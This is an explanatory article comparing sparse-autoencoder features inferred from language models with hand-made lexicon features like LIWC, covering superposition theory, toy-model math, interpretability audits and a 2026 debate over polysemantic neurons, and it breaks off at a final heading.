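# Features inferred from language models by sparse autoencoders, compared with explicit lexicon features

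## What is a feature, and how does inferring one differ from specifying one?

In computer analysis of text, a feature is a property of the text to which a system gives a value. The value can be a yes or no, a count, or a strength. "Is a negative emotion word" is a feature of single words. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples for longer passages.

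People can either specify features or infer them. To specify a feature, they write its definition before looking at any text, as psychologists and social scientists have done for decades, mostly with lists of words. To infer one, they look for recurring structure in the numbers an existing language model computes, then name what they find. Inferring features is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a neural network by taking its computations apart, and the most common tool for it is the sparse autoencoder.

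### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then changes each list, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token that might come next. A token's list of numbers at a given layer is called an activation.

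A list of a few thousand numbers is also a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions, called the activation space. A neuron is the simplest kind of direction in that space, one that runs along a single position in the list. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for layers whose design makes single positions special, for instance by applying a function to each number separately.

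Why care about directions? The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, an older technique that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. Subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", add the one for "woman", and the result lies close to "queen", as if gender had a direction of its own. Many researchers generalise this to the activations of language models. On their hypothesis, which *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) sets out in symbols, an activation is a weighted sum:

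a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …

Here x is the input, φ₁ is the direction of feature 1, and f₁(x) measures how strongly feature 1 is present in x. Suppose that in a two-dimensional space, "negative emotion" has the direction (1, 0) and "French" has the direction (0, 1). The French word "triste" (sad) might then have the activation (2, 1), which is two parts negative emotion and one part French. The values 2 and 1 can depend on the text in arbitrarily complicated ways, but the last step only adds the two directions, weighted by those values.

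Individual neurons often don't correspond to single features. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, so one often cannot read a model neuron by neuron. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

Researchers disagree about what "feature" should mean. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, "any function of the input", includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, "any concept that people understand", excludes properties that a network might learn before people understand them. They preferred the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. Later usage has shifted from the property to whatever represents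 it inside the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word applied to neurons, directions, sparse autoencoder units and parts of circuits. Here, "feature" means the property, and a direction or unit is at most a candidate for representing it.

### A probe, a sparse autoencoder and a lexicon

To build a probe, a researcher names a property, collects texts that people have labelled for it, runs them through the model, and fits a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. The fitting determines the classifier's rule, which may not be the one the researcher had in mind. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) gives the example of a probe that fires on "I am furious". The probe may respond to anger or only to the word "furious", and sentences of that kind cannot show which.

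A sparse autoencoder begins with no named property at all. It is a small network whose only task is to rebuild the activations of a larger one. From an activation h it computes a long list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and from z it computes an approximation of h:

ĥ = b + Dz

The entries of z are the latents. Each column of D is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, and b is a fixed offset. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active latents, which does not guarantee that the latents match any particular structure. After training, each latent has an index number but no name.

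A lexicon is a list that assigns words to named categories. A program looks up each word of a text in the list and counts the words in each category. The standard example in psychology is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). LIWC's *How It Works* gives the illustration of a 1,000-word speech in which 50 words belong to the positive emotion category, so the speech scores 5.0% on that category.

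LIWC's makers and users call its word lists dictionaries. Interpretability researchers also use "dictionary" for the set of directions in D, although that set contains no words and nobody wrote it. Here, *lexicon* always means a list that people can read, and *learned dictionary* always means the directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned.

### Negative emotion by both routes

A lexicon's makers decide, before any text is analyzed, which words count as negative emotion and how that category relates to others. The program then only has to look up each word. In LIWC, every anger word is a negative emotion word by definition. The 2015 version lists "cried" under sadness, negative emotion, overall affect, verbs and past focus, so a single occurrence raises five counts.

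With a sparse autoencoder the order is reversed. The latent comes first, and researchers infer what it might represent by gathering the texts on which it fires and looking for what they share. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, describes the usual shortcut, which is to give these texts to a language model and ask for a common label. For example, Google has released a set of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, including one at layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B with 16,384 latents. On Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, the language model GPT-4o mini labelled number 454 of these "expressions of sadness or negative emotions".

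The site also lists the tokens whose scores the latent's direction raises most, and for number 454 these mostly fit the label. They include "sad" and "sorrow", the German "Trauer", the Indonesian "sedih" and a crying emoji. A lexicon would include the Indonesian word only if someone had thought to add it. The list also includes "Sadler", a surname that shares only its first three letters with "sadness", and no lexicon maker would have added it.

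Other labels look less reliable. Neuronpedia labels one latent from the smaller Gemma-2-2B "references to negative emotions and related concepts". Of the ten tokens it promotes most, nine are forms of "negative" or "negativity" and the tenth is "(-)", which could refer to a blood test result as well as a mood. A latent from a larger learned dictionary for Gemma-2-9B is labeled "negative emotions or experiences", but Neuronpedia's list for it consists almost entirely of hyphens and dashes. These lists are a good reason to test the labels, but they do not refute them, because they describe a latent's effect on the model's output, and a latent can fire on one thing and promote another. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat every label as a hypothesis that has to predict when the latent fires on new texts, including near misses chosen to make the prediction fail.

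A single property can also be split across several latents. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Neuronpedia labels one latent "words related to negative emotions, such as fear, anxiety, and frustration" and also gives it a broader label about emotional distress and psychological states. This latent fires on 0.513% of tokens. Another, which fires on 0.046%, is labeled as concerning negative emotions, "particularly focusing on the feeling of anger". A lexicon maker would have had to specify whether the anger category belongs inside the negative emotion category. Training an autoencoder doesn't determine this, so anyone who wants "negative emotion" as a single feature has to choose which latents to pool.

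### What "exact" can mean

Whether lexicon features are exact and autoencoder features approximate depends on what "exact" means. The word can mean at least three things: that the rule is fully known, that the feature agrees with human judgement of meaning in context, or that the feature corresponds to something the model uses.

A lexicon feature has a known rule by construction. Given the word list, anyone can work out by hand whether the feature fires on a word. However, *Applying LIWC-22 for computational narrative analysis* notes that users cannot view or edit the built-in list in LIWC-22, the current version of the best-known lexicon product, so its rule is fixed but not open to inspection. A latent is also a fixed calculation, and anyone can download the parameters for the Gemma 2 autoencoders, but they don't state the rule in terms of words. The latent's input is an activation, which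 depends on everything the model has computed up to that point, so in general one has to run the model to find out whether the latent fires.

To say that a model uses a feature is a causal claim, so researchers test it by intervening on the feature. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, gave seven models short texts and had them complete the phrase "the emotion implied is:" with one of six emotions. They identified latents that affected the score of a particular emotion, set those latents to zero, and counted how many previously correct answers changed. In Gemma-2-9B, zeroing the earliest emotion latents changed fewer than 20% of these answers, while zeroing those in the final layers changed around 80%. These latents therefore affect the answer, but the late ones are close to the output and may represent the word the model is about to produce rather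 than the emotion in the text.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes this causal test in its definition of a feature, which must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. Prediction alone is weaker evidence because an activation can contain information that the model never uses. Shi and colleagues therefore grade claims on six levels, from "some decoder can extract a trace of this" up to "this explains the computation". These levels don't apply to a lexicon, because it describes texts and not a model. Showing that a model uses the same category as a lexicon requires separate evidence.

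That leaves agreement with human judgement, which neither method guarantees and which people have to measure.

### Precision, recall and coverage

Precision is the share of a feature's firings that are correct. Recall is the share of true cases on which it fires. Coverage is the share of words, meanings or model activity for which a set of features has any entry, whether or not the entry is correct.

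*Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors* (2020) tested the validity of LIWC on 165,754 words that 63 women with breast cancer had written in an online support group. Trained coders had read the texts in context and marked the words that expressed emotion, distinguishing, for example, physical from emotional exhaustion. The table scales the results for LIWC 2015 to 10,000 words, using rounded counts calculated from the published percentages.

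| Quantity | Per 10,000 words |
|---|---|
| Words the coders marked as negative emotion | 90 |
| Words LIWC 2015 counted as negative emotion | 195 |
| Words in both groups | 73 |
| **Precision** (73 of 195) | 37% |
| **Recall** (73 of 90) | 81% |
| Words with an entry in any LIWC emotion category | 610 |
| **Coverage** of the text by those categories (610 of 10,000) | 6.1% |

The LIWC lexicon counts four in five of the words that readers consider negative, but nearly two thirds of the words it counts are wrong by their standard. This can happen even when the lexicon's rule works perfectly as written. Precision is low in good part because negative emotion words are rare. LIWC wrongly counted only about 1.2% of the other words, but there are so many of them that the errors outnumber the correct matches. Precision would probably be even lower in a text with less emotion. The human standard is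 also imperfect. Two further raters who checked a third of the text reached substantial but far from complete agreement (a kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect).

Recall of 81% also depends on how people wrote. The coders marked individual words, but a passage can convey an emotion that none of its words name. Keeman built a test set of such passages. In one, a man finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawal form. He picks up the phone, puts it down, and picks it up again. A matched neutral version keeps the family, the papers and the phone, but the fund has grown. The NRC Emotion Lexicon, a list of about 14,000 English words, had emotion entries for a larger share of the words in the neutral passages (7.1%) than in the emotional ones (6.0%). Keeman had written the passages to defeat word lists and had checked them against this lexicon, so the result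 shows that a lexicon can miss emotion in this way, but not how often it does in ordinary prose. In Keeman's earlier work on 96 passages of this kind, probes on the activations of six models separated emotional from neutral passages perfectly.

The activations therefore contain the information, but no single latent necessarily carries it. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that emotion-related latents predict how pleasant and how arousing people rate words, in English and in Chinese. However, people rated single words out of context, which is closer to what a lexicon records. The pool of latents was also very large, with 8,249 in the English set alone for one Gemma 2 model, about half of the learned dictionary.

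Precision and recall apply to a single latent in the same way as to a lexicon category, once someone has chosen how strong a value counts as firing. A latent's firing rate limits its recall. Latent 454, the one for sadness, fires on 0.285% of tokens in Neuronpedia's sample. If it fired at that rate on the cancer texts, where coders marked 0.9% of words as negative emotion, it could find at most about a third of those words, even if it never fired wrongly. For a whole learned dictionary, coverage is measured on the model's activations instead of the words on the page. It is the part of the activation h that the latents reconstruct as ĥ, and no latent accounts for the difference between the two.

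## How can a network hold more features than it has dimensions?

In the two-dimensional example above, "negative emotion" and "French" had perpendicular directions, so a change in one feature did not affect the reading of the other. Now suppose the same two numbers must also represent "mentions a dog". A plane has no third perpendicular direction, so the direction for "mentions a dog" must overlap with at least one of the other two.

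A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions, which overlap only slightly, grows exponentially with d. This is one reason Elhage and colleagues found superposition plausible. Reading the features back is harder, because when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it gets a false reading. This error is called interference, and its harm depends on how many features are active at once and how the network reads them.

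### A network small enough to inspect

Elhage and colleagues studied the problem in small networks that they trained on invented data instead of text. Each input is a list f of n feature values. A value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into an activation h with only d numbers, where d is smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

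h = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, written wᵢ. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far the activation points along each of these directions. The list b contains one adjustable offset per feature, and ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

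L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a weight that the researchers choose.

Elhage and colleagues studied how a network stores five features of differing importance in two dimensions, and found that it stores more of them when they are sparser. When the features are always active, the network stores the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, in directions that form a pentagon.

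Without the ReLU, the network is purely linear and stores at most d features, however sparse they are, because interference from an extra feature always adds more error than storing the feature removes. The ReLU lets the network store more by removing negative interference. If feature 1 is active and feature 2 is not, a false reading of −0.3 for feature 2 becomes zero and adds no error. A slightly negative offset b can also remove small positive false readings, although it shrinks the true ones too. This filtering works best when only one feature is active, and as S approaches 1, nearly all inputs with any active features have just one.

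### Three features in a plane

The smallest interesting arrangement has three directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The overlap of two directions is their dot product, which here is −1/2 for every pair. So with b = 0, each feature's reading before the ReLU is its own value minus half the sum of the other two values. Let the features be negative emotion, French and "mentions a dog", in that order.

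| Feature values f | Before the ReLU | Readout f̂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1/2, −1/2) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, −1) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0.4) | (0.8, −0.7, −0.1) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A single active feature is recovered exactly. For a sad French text without a dog, both active features are recovered at half strength, which is enough to tell that they are present. In the third row, the dog feature is lost because the recovered value of a feature falls below zero when that feature is less than half as strong as the other active one.

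In the last row the three directions cancel, so h is the same as for a text with none of the features, and no readout of any kind can distinguish the two. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such collisions with colours. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3) have the same activation. When at most two of the three components are present, however, each activation belongs to exactly one colour. The information about the sad French text is therefore still intact in h, and the readout causes the halving.

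The example also contains polysemantic neurons. The first number in h rises with negative emotion and falls with both French and dogs. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees can make each neuron respond to both features, although the directions still don't overlap. Their definition of superposition therefore requires that the directions overlap and that a decoder can recover the features to a stated accuracy.

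Could a better arrangement avoid the overlap of 1/2? Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower limit that holds for any linear readout, once it is scaled to read each feature at full strength. The average squared interference between pairs of features is at least

(n − d) / (d(n − 1))

For three features in two dimensions, this limit is 1/4, the square of 1/2, so the triangle is as good as possible. When features far outnumber dimensions, the limit approaches 1/d. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the typical interference between two features can be as low as about 1/64. In tests by Borobia and colleagues, random directions came within 0.05% of the limit, so low interference alone is not evidence that training produced a special arrangement.

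### How features share the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies. They call it the feature's capacity:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

The numerator depends only on the length of the feature's own direction. The denominator adds up its squared overlaps with all directions, including itself. In the triangle, every feature has

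C = 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3

and the three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. A feature with a direction perpendicular to all others has capacity 1, each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and each corner of a regular pentagon has 2/5. The total can never exceed d, so capacity works like a budget. It measures only how the directions lie, though, and does not say how accurately a particular decoder reads them.

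Scherlis and colleagues worked out how best to divide this limited capacity among features in a simplified network whose target is the sum of squared feature values, each weighted by its importance. In the best solution, giving slightly more capacity to any feature that shares dimensions would reduce the error by the same amount. A feature gets a dimension of its own if more capacity would reduce the error by more than that amount even when the feature already has a full dimension. It gets no capacity if even the first small addition would reduce the error by less than that amount.

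In the model, sparsity affects whether features share dimensions through kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value divided by the square of its average squared value. The model assumes that each feature averages zero. A feature that equals +a or −a with probability p/2 each, and zero otherwise, has kurtosis 1/p. Features share dimensions only when their kurtosis exceeds 3, so features of this kind must be active less than a third of the time. If they are active one time in twenty, those that share have an importance between roughly a tenth of a cut-off and the cut-off itself. The budget determines the cut-off.

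A network may drop some features even when all are equally important and equally frequent. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the model of Elhage and colleagues on 10,000 such features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions, at nearly equal strength, but stored the rest almost not at all. Wider networks stored more, and sufficiently wide ones stored all of them. Leaving a feature out adds the same error at any width, whereas the interference from storing it falls as the network gets wider, so above some width storing every feature gives less error. This width grows in proportion to E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. Beyond it, the remaining error falls roughly as 1/d, where d is the network's width.

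### The same activation through different decoders

In the extreme case, two features, f₁ and f₂, share one dimension. Suppose each is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If their directions are +1 and −1, the activation is a single number, h = f₁ − f₂.

A ReLU decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). It makes a mistake only when both are active, because they then cancel and it reads both as absent. That happens with probability p². Shi and colleagues express the accuracy as R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average:

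R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p)

This is 0.89 when each feature is active a tenth of the time and 0.99 when each is active a hundredth of the time. It approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear decoder can only multiply h by a fixed number and add a constant. The best multiplier for the first feature is 1/2. When that feature is active, its estimate rises by only half as much as it should. When the second feature is active, the estimate for the first falls by half of the second feature's value, even though the first has not changed. R² is exactly 1/2, however rare the features are.

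Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score for a linear probe does not show that a feature is absent. However, the limit of 1/2 applies to estimating the feature's value. A probe that only has to decide whether feature 1 is active can set a threshold at h = 1/2 and be wrong only when both features are active.

### How many dimensions are enough?

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that researchers often treat as one: that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, and that a linear readout can recover each feature from that sum. They ask how many dimensions each claim requires when at most k of n features are active. The table shows how the required number of dimensions grows, ignoring constant factors.

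| Readout | Dimensions | What it recovers | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | k log(n/k) are enough | Every value, exactly | h is exactly Wf; the decoder knows W; W is suitably chosen |
| One linear map | k² log n are enough; (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary | Every value, to within an error ε | Values lie between −1 and 1; for the lower bound, ε is fixed below 1/2 and n exceeds 5k³/ε² |
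| One linear map, then an offset and ReLU | (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary | Which features are active | Values are 0 or 1; k is below √n |

Sparse optimisation picks the list of feature values with the smallest total size among those that would produce the observed activation. For the sad French text in the triangle, the candidates are (1 + t, 1 + t, t) for any number t. If values cannot be negative, the smallest candidate is (1, 1, 0), so sparse optimisation recovers both features at full strength, whereas the ReLU readout halved them. But it has to solve a new problem for every activation, which a single layer of a network cannot do because it only applies one linear map and then a simple function such as ReLU. The last two rows of the table are therefore closer to what the next layer can read.

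The upper bound for a linear map has a short proof. Each feature gets a direction of length 1, which is also used to read it, and all overlaps between directions are smaller than ε/k. At most k features are active, each with a value of at most 1, so the interference on any reading stays below k × ε/k = ε. Random directions have overlaps this small once d exceeds about 4k² ln(n)/ε². For a million features, ten of them active, and a permitted error of 1/2, that is about 22,000 dimensions. With a hundred active, it is 2.2 million, which is more than one dimension per feature, so the guarantee is useless. The total number of features matters much less than the number active at once.

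A linear readout can read a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it, but this does not avoid the quadratic growth. In an example by Garg and colleagues, the stored directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but the reading direction for each is perpendicular to the stored direction of the other, so both readings are perfect. With many features, the table of responses of every reading direction to every stored direction would have to be close to the identity matrix, with values near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere. A table built from only d dimensions cannot be that close when features far outnumber d. Garg and colleagues prove that when d is too small, at least one reading direction picks up noticeable interference from 2k other features. At least k of these interfere with the same sign, and if those k are active together, the error exceeds ε.

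The third row of the table is consistent with the example of two features in one dimension, where the ReLU was essential, because the two results use different standards of success. In the example, the ReLU decoder fails whenever both features are active, but this is rare enough that it hardly affects the average error. The theorem requires the decoder to succeed on every combination of up to k features.

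Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove results on how many active features the readout ReLU(WᵀWf + b) can identify when a network holds n features in d dimensions and each feature is either 0 or 1. If each feature is active at random and independently, and the feature directions are evenly spread with small overlaps, the readout identifies all active features with high probability for up to about d/log n of them. If it must succeed on every combination of active features, the limit is only about √d. Which figure is relevant to text depends on whether features that interfere with one another tend to occur together.

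### Storing a feature and computing with it

So far the network has only had to return the values it received. A language model also has to compute new features from old ones, for instance "sad and in French" from "sad" and "in French".

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Computing each feature's absolute value separately takes two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could serve 20 features this way. When the features were sparse enough, the networks shared neurons among them and still computed useful approximations.

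One of the smaller networks shows how two features can share a neuron. The neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, and passes its result to output A with weight 1/2 and to output B with weight 2. If B is −1, the neuron's value is 1/2, so output B correctly receives 1 and output A receives a small error of 1/4. If A is 1, the neuron's value is 2, so output A correctly receives 1 but output B receives an error of 4. A second neuron suppresses output B in that case, and the final ReLU removes the negative remainder. The sharing works because the network puts most of the interference on output B, where it can cancel the error.

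A network needs more dimensions to compute features than to store them. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) about networks that compute N features of the form "A and B". Storing N such yes-or-no features, with few active at a time, takes a number of dimensions that grows like log N, while computing them takes a width that grows at least like √(N log N). This lower bound applies to a network design that must be able to produce the N outputs in any requested order, because its weights have to specify that order, which takes about N log N bits. A layer that connects d neurons to d others has d² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of layers, d² must be at least of order N log N. A network for one particular set of outputs may need less width.

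Training may not find a way to share neurons among features even when sharing would help. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to 100 sparse features. The error was lower than if the network had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so the network seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the target itself mixed the features together, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

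Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the task with a clean target. Training on squared error again produced a network that handled only half the features. Training on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, produced a network that spread its errors evenly and used five to seven of its 50 neurons for each feature. So whether a network computes in superposition can depend on the error measure used in training.

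If a linear map can read a combination of features, such as "sad and in French", from a model's activations, that is weak evidence that the model learned to compute the combination. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that a linear map can read every combination "A and B" from suitable networks with *random* weights.

### What the theory takes for granted

All these results depend on the assumption that activations are weighted sums of fixed directions. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves in activation space and some concepts in several dimensions. The width bounds do not cover these cases.

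The results also require features to be sparse, and many require them to be independent. Features of text are often related. Anger, for example, normally comes with negative emotion. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues found that training tends to give features that occur together perpendicular directions, or similar directions if there is no room for that. Features that rarely occur together tend to get opposite directions, where their interference does little harm. If there is room for only one direction for two related features a and b, the network stores their combination (a + b)/√2 and drops the difference, so someone looking for a and b separately would find neither.

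The strongest assumption is that someone already has a list of the true features. Elhage and colleagues could check what their networks stored because they had invented the features. The decoders in the width theorems use directions that are known or that the decoder's designer could choose. Nobody has such a list for a trained language model. It is an empirical question whether the model's activations have this structure at all, and even if they do, the activations alone may not determine which directions correspond to the true features.

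## Do trained language models store features this way?

Many neurons in trained language models are polysemantic, and researchers have often taken this as evidence of superposition. Interesting Engineering's *What makes AI brains tick?* describes a neuron in one small model that responds to academic references, English conversations, web requests and Korean text. A model with more features than neurons would have to use some neurons for more than one feature.

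However, as in the 45-degree rotation example, a model with enough dimensions for all its features can produce the same mixtures. Looking at neurons one at a time therefore does not show whether a model has more features than dimensions, and counting the features would require a complete list of them, which nobody has.

Polysemantic neurons may have other causes too. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, cites work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which they arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. The survey therefore treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Its main evidence for the hypothesis comes from sparse autoencoders, which have extracted millions of latents from activations with far fewer dimensions. Many of these latents are easier to interpret than neurons, and changing some of them changes the model's output.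 But researchers choose the number of latents before training, so having many latents does not by itself show that the model has many features. The survey adds that such methods can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition.

### Where rotation matters

Rotation is a less likely explanation in one part of a language model. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which processes each token separately. In its basic form, the MLP block computes

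Δh = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

and the model adds the result to h. Here h is the token's running list of numbers, to which every block adds its output. Researchers call it the residual stream. W₁ turns h into a longer list, σ is a simple function such as ReLU, and W₂ turns the result back into a list of the original length. The entries of the longer list, after σ, are the values of the MLP neurons.

Because σ acts on each entry separately, rotating the axes of the longer list would change what the block computes. Training may therefore favor features that line up with MLP neurons. The residual stream has no such preferred axes, because rotating it and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the model's computation unchanged. So a polysemantic MLP neuron is more surprising than a mixed position in the residual stream, and most of the evidence below concerns MLP neurons.

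### What the early searches found

Gurnee and colleagues, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), tested whether the results from toy models also hold for full-scale language models. They used sparse probes, each of which uses only a few neurons. If a probe can detect a property well from a single neuron, that neuron may be dedicated to the property, but if the probe needs several neurons, the model has spread the property across them.

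Researchers who probed the Pythia models, a family of open language models, found both neurons dedicated to one feature and polysemantic neurons, which respond to several. One neuron responded to French text, and another fired on six unrelated phrases. A probe could also recover some concepts cleanly from combinations of a few polysemantic neurons. The two individual neurons fit the toy model's prediction that common, important features get their own dimensions while rarer ones share, since French is common in training text and any particular phrase is rare. This evidence is not decisive, because rotating the features relative to the neurons would also spread a feature across several neurons. Probes are also limited to finding properties that someone has labeled.

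Bills and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, started from the neurons instead. They tried to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, with the help of the newer model GPT-4. Their procedure had three steps:

1. GPT-4 received texts on which a neuron fired, with the neuron's value for each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 received only the description and some text, and predicted the neuron's value for each token.
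3. The researchers computed the correlation between the predicted and the actual values.

The square of this correlation is the share of the neuron's variance that the description accounts for. Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, had descriptions that accounted for more than half of that variance.

How demanding is that threshold? Suppose that a neuron is either on or off, that it is off most of the time, and that the predictions are too. The squared correlation is then approximately

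r² ≈ precision × recall

where precision and recall are those of the predicted firings. Now let the neuron fire equally often on two unrelated things, and let the description cover one of them perfectly and omit the other. Precision is 1 and recall is 1/2, so the description accounts for about half the variance. If the described half is slightly more common than the other, the neuron passes. A passing score is therefore no guarantee of a single meaning.

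A low score is just as ambiguous, because the neuron may have no simple meaning, or GPT-4 may have written a poor description or predicted badly from a good one. The 1.7% is best read as the result of one procedure using 2023 tools. Researchers soon applied the same procedure to sparse autoencoder latents, which scored higher than neurons.

Some recent work still attributes low scores mainly to the neurons. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe polysemantic neurons as widespread and argue that it is hard to capture a neuron's several meanings by describing it in a single pass. They propose a system of several AI agents to describe neurons.

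### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Nick Cammarata drew the opposite conclusion in an essay of 15 October 2026, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". Cammarata launched OpenAI's 2023 effort to automate interpretability and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The essay, which the newsletter thezvi quotes at length, attributes the polysemantic neurons in early models to "several ordinary, mostly fixable" causes, not to superposition. According to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender cómo*, the main causes were network designs that hampered learning in the deeper layers, imperfect visualisation tools, and evaluation methods that could pass a plausible but incorrect explanation.

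*Zoom In*, a 2020 essay that Cammarata co-wrote, was already optimistic about understanding neurons and the connections between them, and it showed how a network detects a car by combining wheels and windows. But its best-known example is a neuron that responds to unrelated concepts. Neuron 4e:55 of Inception v1, Google's 2014 image-recognition model, fires for both cats and cars.

Cammarata now thinks that cats' faces and car fronts share a V shape, and clarified in a revision of 30 October that neuron 4e:55 still detects cats and cars. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to other pointed shapes, such as a bullet train's nose or a pool table's corner, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it fires for foxes' faces but not for a dobermann's face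 or a snail's shell. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in Inception v1 that detect a pose shared by different objects.

The essay proposes that most of the remaining cases come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another, in a frontier language model, fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters. The Bengali text, once translated, and the addresses, once decoded, also contained "pr" words.

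Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which features share a neuron. In the toy models, two features can share a dimension with little added error if they rarely occur together, whatever they mean. Recursive generalization predicts that the meanings sharing a neuron will be more closely related than chance would produce.

### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata also audited the neurons of two language models with modern AI tools. The table sets the results beside those of 2023.

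| Model and year of audit | Units examined | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | The description accounts for more than half the variance | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots | Roughly 90% |

A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. Of the other poles in Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, about 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand roughly 2 to 4%. Cammarata calls this audit preliminary. The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and leaves the details to a companion paper.

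As thezvi warns, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The first two rows concern the same model, whose neurons have not changed since 2023. Sampling error for 500 neurons is only about four percentage points, so nearly all of the difference between those rows must come from better descriptions or a different scoring standard. Scoring the new descriptions with the 2023 procedure would show how much each contributes.

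The third row also counts poles rather than whole neurons. A neuron can have two clean poles and still have two meanings, if its positive values indicate one thing and its negative values an unrelated one. Even ignoring this, 90% of poles passing does not mean that 90% of neurons pass at both ends. The share would be about 81% if a neuron's two poles passed or failed independently.

The figures also depend on thresholds, and thezvi's summary of the claim allows for "some use of low-level activations". This is a large exception because interference in a wide model can be slight and would appear as weak activations. A neuron could seem to represent a single feature when it fires strongly and still respond weakly to many others. An audit based mainly on strong activations would miss those weak responses.

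### When do several meanings count as one?

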